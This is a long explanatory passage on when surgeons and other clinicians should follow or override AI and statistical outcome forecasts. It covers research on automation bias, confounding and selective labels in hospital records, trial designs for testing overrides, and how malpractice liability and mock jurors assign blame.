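Suppose a program makes yes-or-no forecasts for 100 patients and ten are wrong. One clinician overrides eight of those ten but also overrides 12 of the 90 correct forecasts. This clinician makes 14 errors (two from following wrong forecasts and 12 from overriding correct ones), while a colleague who always follows the program makes ten. In an experiment that tested only the wrong forecasts, the first clinician would appear much better than the colleague.

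The counts in the study by Chanda and colleagues imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, while the physicians' final answers were right in 608. The physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one 17 times when the AI was wrong, but 61 times they were wrong at first and did not adopt the AI's right answer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists also disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

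Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but in surgery they rarely are. Suppose the program forecasts that each of the 100 patients will die even with an operation. Following a wrong forecast means not operating on someone whom surgery would have saved. Overriding a correct one puts a dying patient through a useless operation. If the first error is five times as bad as the second, always following the forecast causes 10 × 5 = 50 units of harm, while the vigilant clinician's decisions cause 2 × 5 + 12 = 22.

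| Harm of following a wrong forecast, if overriding a right one counts as 1 | Always follow | Override 8 wrong and 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 | 22 |

The top row could describe forecasts that patients will recover without surgery, if the surgeon can still operate later on those who don't. Following a wrong forecast then delays surgery, while overriding a correct one leads to an unnecessary operation.

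The general rule is to override a forecast when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the harm of following a wrong forecast divided by the harm of overriding a right one. That chance must be above 50% if the harms are equal, but only above 17% if c = 5. Of the 20 forecasts the vigilant clinician overrode, eight (40%) were wrong, so these overrides do more harm than good if the harms are equal and more good than harm if c = 5.

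The surgeon can often check a doubtful forecast before deciding, for example by repeating a scan or correcting an entry. If a check always revealed the truth, checking those 20 forecasts would leave only the two errors the clinician never suspected. Even if all errors were equally harmful, checking would be worthwhile as long as each check did less than 40% (8/20) of the harm of an error. An hour's delay might meet that condition for a planned cancer operation but not for a patient with a ruptured artery.

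### Estimating first

Clinicians are commonly advised to record their own estimate before seeing the forecast, which should keep the forecast from anchoring their judgement. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 physicians working through diagnostic cases. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

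This is evidence against estimating first as a way to raise accuracy with a good tool. It is little evidence about whether estimating first protects people from a bad tool, since the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored nearly 90%. When the AI is this accurate, anything that makes people keep their own answers is likely to lower their scores. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, cites early experiments in which people who decided first relied less on wrong advice.

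Writing down an estimate first is not a complete safeguard. Chanda's physicians all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, yet they abandoned 17 of 48 right answers. A written estimate may be more useful for exposing a disagreement, because a surgeon who sees a calculator's 2% first may never think of 12%. If the surgeon has already written 12%, the gap is a reason to look for a missing entry, such as the unchecked heart failure box.

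Patients may also prefer that doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine eye consultations. Participants trusted a decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of an image, but this difference disappeared if the doctor had judged the images independently first.

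### Showing uncertainty

A forecast of a 20% risk of death shows that the patient's outcome is uncertain, but not how accurate the 20% figure is. If the figure came from 25 similar patients, five of whom died, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. With 10,000 patients, the range would be about 19% to 21%. Surgeons have more reason to trust their own judgement when the forecast is based on few patients.

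There is little evidence on whether showing clinicians an AI's certainty helps. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only two that tested this. One found that it improved diagnosis overall but made clinicians perform worse when the AI was highly certain, perhaps because they stopped checking. The safety of a confidence display therefore depends on how well calibrated it is. The review also includes a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when it gave instructions than when it presented information neutrally. That favours giving surgeons a probability without a recommendation, if the aim is to limit over-reliance.

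### Explaining the forecast

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would catch a model's errors if they could see its reasons, as many designers had hoped. Their randomised study used written cases and gave some clinicians advice from systematically biased models. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made diagnosis less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

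Later evidence is more mixed but does not overturn that result. Of the 13 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The format of the explanation may matter. In a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reported in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists performed best when shown step-by-step reasoning, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

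Chanda's study suggests why explanations can lead physicians to accept a wrong answer. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in two of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers did not assign this belief at random, so physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, a relevant citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A surgical calculator that lists age and anaemia as the reasons for a high risk could have the same effect, since the patient may be old and anaemic even if the forecast is wrong.

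### Warnings and second readers

The wording of a warning about AI error can affect how often people are misled. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of cells with the help of an AI that was wrong about one ambiguous type. Participants told that the AI was 20% wrong misclassified 13% of these images, while those told that it was 80% correct misclassified 20% and those told nothing misclassified 29%. The warning did not seem to affect performance when the AI was right. However, this was a simple visual task, not a clinical decision.

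Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases, a far higher rate than a useful clinical tool would produce. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence here that a remedy can help physicians who face wrong advice, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

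Neither experiment included a warning about a known error, such as the calculator's tendency to underestimate pneumonia at the Istanbul hospital. Such a warning would be more useful than a general call for caution, because the surgeon would know which way to adjust. But if a hospital knows the size of the error, it would do better to recalibrate the model than to rely on every surgeon to remember the correction.

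The traffic light works as a second reader, which can also raise false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong about ten of 100 patients, and a second model is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the first. They will disagree on 26 patients: eight for whom only the first model is wrong (10 × 0.8) and 18 for whom only the second is (90 × 0.2). Disagreement is therefore a reason to check the forecast rather than reverse it. If both models were trained on similar records, they will share more errors, so their agreement will be weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

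A second surgeon who sees the forecast and the first surgeon's opinion before examining the patient may repeat the anaesthetist's mistake in the colon example. The second surgeon is more likely to notice that nobody has checked the heart if they make their own estimate before seeing either.

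## What records of followed and overridden forecasts can prove

Hospital records usually don't show which advice was wrong, because they show how each patient fared with surgery or without it, but never both. Counting survivors after followed and overridden forecasts can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the surgeon or the forecast was right. Researchers who plant errors in an experiment don't have this problem, because they already know which advice was wrong.

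### When surgeons operate on the fittest

Suppose a model puts the risk of death with surgery at 60% for each of 100 patients, and the advice is not to operate. The model is right on average, so 60 would die if surgeons operated on all 100. The surgeons follow the advice for 80 patients but override it for the 20 who look fittest, whose true risk is 30%. The true risk for the other 80 is therefore 67.5%, since 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.675 = 60.

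Six of the 20 die, but the model predicted 12 deaths. Anyone checking the forecasts against the results of surgery would conclude that the model overstates the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then halved all its forecasts, patients like the other 80 would get a forecast of 30% when their true risk is 67.5%.

The opposite error appears if surgeons override the advice only as a last resort, for the 20 sickest patients.

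| Patients who have surgery against advice | True risk | Deaths predicted | Deaths expected | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 fittest | 30% | 12 | 6 | Twice too pessimistic |
| 20 chosen at random | 60% | 12 | 12 | Accurate |
| The 20 sickest | 90% | 12 | 18 | Too optimistic |

The model is the same in all three rows.

We also can't tell from the hospital's record whether the surgeons were right to operate on the fittest 20, even though 14 of them lived, because it doesn't show how many would have died without surgery. If 20% would have died, operating caused two extra deaths (six instead of four), but if 50% would have died, it saved four lives (six deaths instead of ten).

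Comparing the patients who had surgery against the advice with the 80 who didn't have surgery is even more misleading. If half of those 80 die, the death rate is 50% where surgeons followed the advice and 30% where they overrode it. Overriding then seems to save lives, even if it caused two deaths.

If the true risk were 60% for everyone and surgeons had picked 20 patients at random, six or fewer deaths would occur less than 1% of the time. So either the surgeons could recognise fitter patients, or the model is too pessimistic about everybody. The hospital should recalibrate the model only in the second case, but the death count can't show which explanation is right.

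### Confounding by indication and selective labels

This is confounding by indication, the same distortion that may explain the Moscow results. English hospital records show that it can bias comparisons for or against surgery. *Effectiveness of emergency surgery for five common acute conditions* (Hutchings, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) covers emergency admissions to 175 hospitals. Among patients with appendicitis, 0.5% of those who had emergency surgery were severely frail, compared with 2.0% of those who did not. For diverticular disease, which affects small pouches in the bowel wall, the figures were 7.9% and 4.0%. A simple count of outcomes would therefore tend to make surgery look better than it is for appendicitis and worse than it is for diverticular disease.

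Computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases them, so the judge's decisions determine which predictions anyone can check.

The gap is lopsided. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains this from experience at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the program would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When the officer refused someone the program would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment to check. A register of operations has the same gap because it leaves out patients who did not have surgery when the advice was to operate.

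Surgical decisions are also harder to judge than lending decisions because the outcome of refusing is uncertain. A refused loan applicant can't default, but a patient may live or die with or without surgery, and the records show only the outcome of the option chosen.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

If doctors withhold treatment from 50 patients because a computer forecasts their deaths, and all 50 die, the forecast has a perfect record even if treatment would have saved 20 of them. This is a self-fulfilling forecast. The more often doctors follow it, the more accurate it looks, because they can only find out that a patient could have survived by overriding it.

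The problem is especially hard to spot when the forecast is yes-or-no. If the model had instead given a calibrated probability, 60%, then 50 deaths in 50 patients would have been an obvious mismatch. But if the developers then retrained the model on the new records, it would learn that such patients always die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies an artificial lung to anyone with a forecast chance of survival below 10%. If the rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse, and the hospital wouldn't find out whether later improvements in the technology could have helped them.

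Doctors' own predictions can have the same effect. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and patients who are expected to do poorly may not be offered neurosurgery. In the British head injury study of 1993, clinicians who had computer forecasts reduced intensive care for the patients with the worst forecasts.

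It is hard to establish how many of those who die could have recovered. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 comatose patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts discussed each case, then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment. At least one expert put that chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, but at 10% or more in only 14%. Every expert who reviewed the case put it at 10% or more in only 18 cases.

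Most of these patients would therefore probably have died anyway. But the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and nobody can check their estimates. The timing also raises doubt, because half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke took longer than 91 hours. A model trained on such records would treat all 1,431 deaths as proof that recovery was impossible.

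### How an accurate model can do harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that checking a model's accuracy after a hospital adopts it may not reveal any damage. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse once doctors use it, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

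Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone decides to stop treating the patients whom a model expects to die soonest, to spare them the side effects. The model correctly forecasts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

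Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20 without it. If the new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, 20 more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

A good policy can have the opposite effect. Suppose that, with usual care, 30 of 100 high-risk surgical patients would die, and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would. The hospital gives the high-risk group extra care, as the Danish bowel cancer programme did, and only 15 of them die.

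| Use of the forecast | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor forecast | 100 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Give extra care to patients with a poor forecast | 40 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged the two models by AUC would keep the one that led to 20 additional deaths and might drop the one that prevented 15.

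Calibration reveals more, but it can't show by itself whether a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed anyone's chances. Either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. A forecast that improves care must therefore become less well calibrated, unless someone updates it. More deaths than forecast may mean that the model is doing harm or that sicker patients are arriving.

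The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Surgeons have always chosen which patients to operate on, so a hospital can't tell directly from a change in a surgical model's AUC whether the model is helping or harming patients. The warning still applies. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models focuses on predictive performance.

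### Adjusting for recorded differences

Analysts often try to remove confounding by comparing patients who had different treatments but the same age, diagnosis, frailty and other recorded details. This gives the right answer only if no unrecorded fact influenced both the surgeon's choice and the patient's outcome, and if every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment.

The first assumption is especially doubtful for overrides, because surgeons often override a forecast when they have noticed something the model lacks. In the example of 100 patients, everyone had the same forecast, so adjusting for it would change nothing, and the data don't include the fitness that guided the surgeons. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded facts makes evaluations of a model misleading, and points out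 that existing methods in computer science assume no such facts exist.

The requirement that every patient could have had either treatment is not met when all surgeons would choose the same one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that people whom every expert would turn down never appear among the cases with known outcomes. If no surgeon would clamp a porcelain aorta, even millions of records can't show how often patients survive clamping.

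A more modest approach is to work out the range of answers that the data allow. Of the 100 patients, 20 had surgery and six of them died. If none of the other 80 would have died in surgery, the overall risk would be 6%, and if all of them would have, it would be 86%. The model's 60% is compatible with the record, but so is every other figure in that range. If we assume that the patients surgeons turned down were at least as ill as those they accepted, the lower limit rises to 30%.

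The range narrows as surgeons operate on more people. With 90 operations and 50 deaths, it would run only from 50% to 60%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction, giving a range when the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded information and a single estimate only under the assumptions that adjustment needs.

### Comparing surgeons who override at different rates

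If patients reach surgeons more or less by chance, as with an on-call rota, comparing surgeons can take the place of an experiment. Suppose a program recommends surgery for 1,000 patients, and the rota sends half to surgeons who rarely override the program and half to surgeons who often do.

| | Patients | Had surgery | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons who rarely override | 500 | 450 (90%) | 100 (20%) |
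| Surgeons who often override | 500 | 350 (70%) | 120 (24%) |

The second group performed 100 fewer operations and lost 20 more patients. Surgery would therefore have saved about 20 of every 100 patients whose treatment depended on who was on call:

Effect of surgery on the risk of death = difference in death rates / difference in operation rates = (20% − 24%) / (90% − 70%) = −20 percentage points.

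In statistical terms, the surgeon's tendency to operate is an instrumental variable. The calculation compares the two groups of surgeons' patients, rather than patients who had surgery with those who didn't, so it can work even when surgeons act on facts that nobody recorded. But it requires that the two groups of surgeons differ only in how often they operate. If those who rarely override also provide better care after surgery, that care accounts for some of the 20 lives. The method also assumes that the surgeons who operate more would operate on every patient the others would. The result doesn't apply to patients for whom all the surgeons would have made the same decision.

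Hutchings and colleagues used this method on a large scale, though without computer forecasts. They measured each hospital's tendency to operate by the share of similar emergency patients it had operated on in the previous 12 months. The outcome was how many of the first 90 days a patient spent alive and out of hospital, counted as zero for anyone who died.

| Condition | Had emergency surgery | Difference in days with surgery, all patients | Patients without frailty | Patients with severe frailty |
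|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 92.3% | −0.7 | −0.2 | −21.0 |
| Gallstone disease | 21.6% | +0.6 | +0.9 | −5.7 |
| Diverticular disease | 11.4% | −2.7 | +5.4 | −38.9 |
| Abdominal wall hernia | 58.8% | −0.1 | +2.3 | −19.5 |
| Blocked bowel | 30.5% | +3.3 | +18.2 | −34.5 |

Averaged over all patients, emergency surgery had no clear effect for any of the five conditions, but severely frail patients did much worse with it for all five. If this is right, surgeons are often correct to override advice to operate on such patients, at least when the model ignores frailty.

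The size of the losses calls for some caution. Only 416 severely frail patients with appendicitis went without emergency surgery, out of 268,144 admissions, so the estimate for that group relies heavily on the statistical model. Hospitals that operate more may also differ in other ways. Hutchings and colleagues adjusted for each hospital's past death and emergency admission rates. They also checked whether patients' recorded characteristics were similar at hospitals with high and low tendencies to operate, but no check can show that unrecorded characteristics were similar.

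Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which compares people with a model by using differences between decision-makers. As a surgical example, suppose two surgeons each see 100 similar patients. The first operates on 80, of whom 16 die. The second, who is stricter, operates on 60, of whom nine die (15%). The analyst removes the 20 patients with the highest forecast risk from the first surgeon's 80. If ten of those 20 died, six deaths remain among 60 patients (10%), so the model selected patients better than the stricter surgeon did.

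Contraction suits bail decisions better than surgery, because a surgeon's skill affects whether the patient survives, while a judge's skill doesn't affect whether a released defendant turns up in court. The method also leaves out what happens to patients who don't have surgery, so a model would score better for rejecting risky patients whom an operation would have saved.

Some people may be better at overriding than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study by Angelova and colleagues in which some of 62 judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The better judges seemed to pick out more useful signals from information the algorithm lacked. Identifying such surgeons would take a lot of data. A surgeon whose overrides are right half the time has about a 17% chance of being right in at least seven of ten, so about ten of 62 such surgeons would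 appear skilled by luck.

### What hospitals could record

A few extra entries would make hospital records much more informative.

| Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's estimates with and without surgery, made before seeing the forecast | Comparing patients whom both the surgeon and the model rated alike |
| The forecast and the time it appeared | Counting outcomes from the same moment for everyone, including those who die before reaching theatre |
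| The decision and the main reason for any override | Finding overrides that had nothing to do with the patient's chances |
| The outcome of every patient, with or without surgery | Seeing what happened to those whom surgeons turned down |

In the example of 100 patients, the surgeons might have written 30% for the fittest 20 before seeing the model's 60%. An analyst could then look for other patients with the same two figures who missed surgery because no theatre was free. Their death rate would give a fair idea of how such patients fare without an operation. This depends on surgeons recording the real reason for not operating, and a surgeon who has doubts about a patient may find it easier to write "no theatre".

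The largest gap is in outcomes for patients who do not have surgery, and British hospitals have begun to fill it. *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies* (Darbyshire, Kostakis and colleagues, 2023) found that 43.7% of 3,997 patients with intestinal emergencies at one Portsmouth hospital had no operation. *Characterisation of older patients that require, but do not undergo, emergency laparotomy* followed 750 unoperated patients aged 65 or over from 64 British centres for 90 days.

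Since April 2024, the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit has also covered patients who don't have surgery. It collects much of the same information about both groups, which should make them easier to compare. Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, so better data should help, though it won't remove confounding by indication.

### Randomising who sees the forecast

Researchers can randomize whether the decision-maker sees a forecast, even where the law or medical ethics requires a person to decide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this design at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program recommended either release without a deposit or cash bail in each of 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

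The judge's decisions differed from the program's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. Most of the disagreement was evidently not a reaction to the program, which a study without the hidden group could not have shown.

Random assignment also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to each of two groups. Without recommendations, judges release 700 without bail, of whom 100 commit a crime and 600 don't. With recommendations, they release 720, of whom 90 commit a crime and 630 don't. The second group has ten fewer harmful releases. Because both groups have roughly the same number of harmless defendants, it also has about 30 fewer people who had to post bail needlessly. We can estimate this difference without knowing how many harmless defendants had to post bail in either group.

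In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that following the program every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The overrides therefore seem to have helped on the whole, but this result comes from one simple scoring system in one court and doesn't carry over to surgery.

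The bail analysis assumes that a recommendation can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. A surgical forecast can affect the outcome in ways other than the decision to operate, such as by leading to an intensive care bed or an extra heart test. A surgical trial can avoid the assumption by comparing how all patients fare with and without the forecast displayed, whether or not they have surgery. Such a trial would show whether displaying the forecast helps, but not which overrides were right.

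Surgeons may also apply what they learn from visible forecasts to patients whose forecasts are hidden. Randomising clinicians instead of patients limits this carry-over, and van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best way to show that a model is safe to use. It needs more patients, however, because one surgeon's patients tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per surgeon and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, it needs about twice as many patients as a trial that randomises patients individually (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

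Detecting whether forecasts reduce deaths can require very large groups of patients. If seeing the forecast changes the decision for five patients in 100, and each change lowers that patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, the overall death rate falls by one point. Detecting a fall from 15% to 14% with 80% power takes about 19,000 patients in each group.

### Randomising the disputed decisions

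A more direct test would focus on patients for whom the surgeon's decision differs from the model's recommendation. The surgeon records a decision, the model produces a recommendation, and if the two differ, the team follows one chosen at random. This is ethical only if the surgeon and the patient both find either option acceptable.

The trial can be far smaller because every patient in it is a disputed case. If the death rate is 45% under one party's choices and 25% under the other's, about 170 patients are enough, but they would be hard to find. If 5% of cases are disputed and half of those patients agree to take part, the hospitals would have to run about 6,800 forecasts. The Moscow programme had seven overrides in five years, so at that rate it would have needed more than a century to find 170 patients.

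The trial should report the two kinds of dispute separately. Surgeons might be right when they refuse an operation the program recommends and wrong when they insist on one it advises against. Pooling the results could then suggest that surgeon and program are equally good.

Surgeons would also exclude from a randomized trial the patients about whom they felt most certain. No surgeon would, for example, let chance decide whether to clamp a porcelain aorta. The result would therefore apply only to disagreements in which the surgeon had some doubt, and it could understate the value of overrides if the excluded ones were the best. Researchers could at least record how many patients were excluded and how they fared.

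### What researchers have to report

Two reporting guidelines are relevant here, but neither covers all the information needed to judge an override. DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies in which an AI system influences the care of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and described it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). A surgical study that followed its checklist would have to report how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether the system changed their minds.

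The checklist doesn't require researchers to report patients' outcomes after each kind of override or to include a comparison group. Vasey and colleagues reason that early studies are usually too small to show whether a system works. Researchers can also satisfy an item by stating that they did not examine the matter.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for reporting studies that build a prediction model or test its accuracy. It replaces a 2015 version. Researchers should describe the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, "if relevant". This is nearly always relevant for a surgical forecast, because readers can't tell an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one unless they know how many of the patients who died had treatment withheld. The checklist has no item on overrides.

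*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of head and neck cancer treatment, argues that studies should document from the start how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations. Researchers often test a model's accuracy first and study how clinicians use it later. In surgery there is a practical reason to start early, because once surgeons have begun using a forecast, it is too late to find out what they would have estimated for those patients without it.

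## Who answers for the decision

When a patient comes to harm after an operation, or after a surgeon decides against one, a court can't wait for a randomised trial and has to assess the decision from whatever the hospital recorded. The surgeon, the hospital and the developer of the forecast might each have to answer for it. No well-known judgment concerns a surgeon who followed or overrode a computed forecast of outcome. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that there are still too few negligence cases involving medical AI of any kind to study. The best guides are therefore ordinary negligence law and experiments on how people assign blame.

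### Surgeon, hospital and developer

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the injury. A surgeon breaks the duty by acting as no reasonably careful surgeon would have acted in the circumstances. English law is similar. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and since *Bolitho* (1997), that body's opinion must also stand up to logic. A bad outcome alone doesn't prove negligence under any of these tests.

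The surgeon is the most obvious person to sue. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts treat AI that only advises as a tool, and hold the professional who accepts or rejects the advice responsible for the final decision. Patients can also sue the hospital that employs the surgeon, and the hospital can be at fault in its own right. If a hospital knew that its pneumonia forecasts were far too low, as they were in Istanbul, and kept showing them to surgeons uncorrected, it would be unfair to blame only the surgeon who trusted them.

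Developers have been harder to hold liable. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on Britain and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to do so. In the United States, under the long-standing learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the doctor of a danger doesn't have to warn the patient as well. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI advises a clinician than when it advises patients directly. Surgical forecasts usually go to a clinician, so a developer who had clearly told surgeons that a model ignores frailty could argue that allowing for it was the surgeons' job.

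Courts can allow claims against software companies to proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), an American appeals court revived a claim that a hospital ordering system's screen had misled doctors about the care they had scheduled.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, points out that it is difficult to establish what caused an error if nobody can see how a model reached its result. A new European Product Liability Directive should make it easier for patients to prove their claims. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. However, it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

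Clinicians disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a harmful AI result, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share that responsibility.

### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

When deciding liability, it is more useful to call a forecast wrong if correct patient data or a sound model would have produced a clearly different figure, because a single death can't show an error in the forecast.

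| | Surgeon followed the forecast | Surgeon overrode the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast right | The harm was a known risk, and the decision is hard to fault | The surgeon needs a reason that other surgeons would respect |
| Forecast wrong | Liability depends on who should have found the error | The doubt was justified, but the forecast may still count against the surgeon in court |

A surgeon who follows a correct forecast is unlikely to be liable for the decision to operate, but can still be liable for operating carelessly or for failing to tell the patient about the risk.

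When a surgeon follows a wrong forecast, who is responsible depends on the source of the error. If the surgeon left the heart failure field at "No" without checking a patient with swollen ankles for the condition, a court might well find that a careful surgeon would have checked. If the surgeon entered "Yes" and a programming fault dropped the answer, the developer would be the better party to sue. If the developer had issued a correction that the hospital never installed, the hospital would bear much of the blame.

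A surgeon who overrides a forecast that proves correct has to explain why. The Danish team that wanted to operate on a high-risk patient because her tumour would not stop bleeding had a reason any surgeon could assess. A surgeon who had only a bad feeling about a patient would find the decision harder to justify, even though the SNAP-2 study suggests that clinicians' impressions contain information that is not in the scores.

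The patient also has to show that the override changed the outcome, and the forecast can be evidence on this. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

The same reasoning could produce sharp differences in surgery. A surgeon might unreasonably refuse to operate on a patient who is certain to die without surgery. If the operation offered a 60% chance of survival, it would probably have saved the patient, and the family could recover full damages for the death. If it offered a 40% chance, they would recover nothing for the death. A forecast that was 20 points too low could therefore defeat a good claim. Some American states avoid this by compensating patients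 for a lost chance.

Overriding a wrong forecast should be the safest choice legally, but it may not look that way afterwards. Suppose a program estimates a frail patient's risk of dying from surgery at 2% when the real risk is 30%, and the surgeon declines to operate. If the patient then dies of the disease, the family's lawyer can show the court the 2% estimate, but nobody can show how the operation would have gone.

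*Ethical and Legal Challenges* also reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for ignoring an accurate tool once its use becomes standard. This argument supports a duty to consult a forecast more convincingly than a duty to obey it, and the American MIPS measure rewards only consulting one.

### How mock jurors assign blame

American juries often decide what a reasonable doctor would have done. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge the decision of a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor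 could have made that decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint.

| Average rating (higher means less blame) | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
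| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, by 1.9 points in the original study. Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give an unusual dose and gave standard care instead were judged no more favourably than those who followed it, and in 2020 they scored slightly lower. Many lawyers had expected the opposite, since negligence law traditionally favours standard care.

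Later results have matched the original pattern more closely than the original effect size. Among Americans, the gap for standard advice was only 0.7 points in 2023. Ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice were statistically equivalent in all three newer groups, which means only that any difference was probably smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 to 0.8 points. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German physicians, like the public, considered both standard care and the AI's advice, but a simple preference for following the AI would fit the physicians' ratings about as well.

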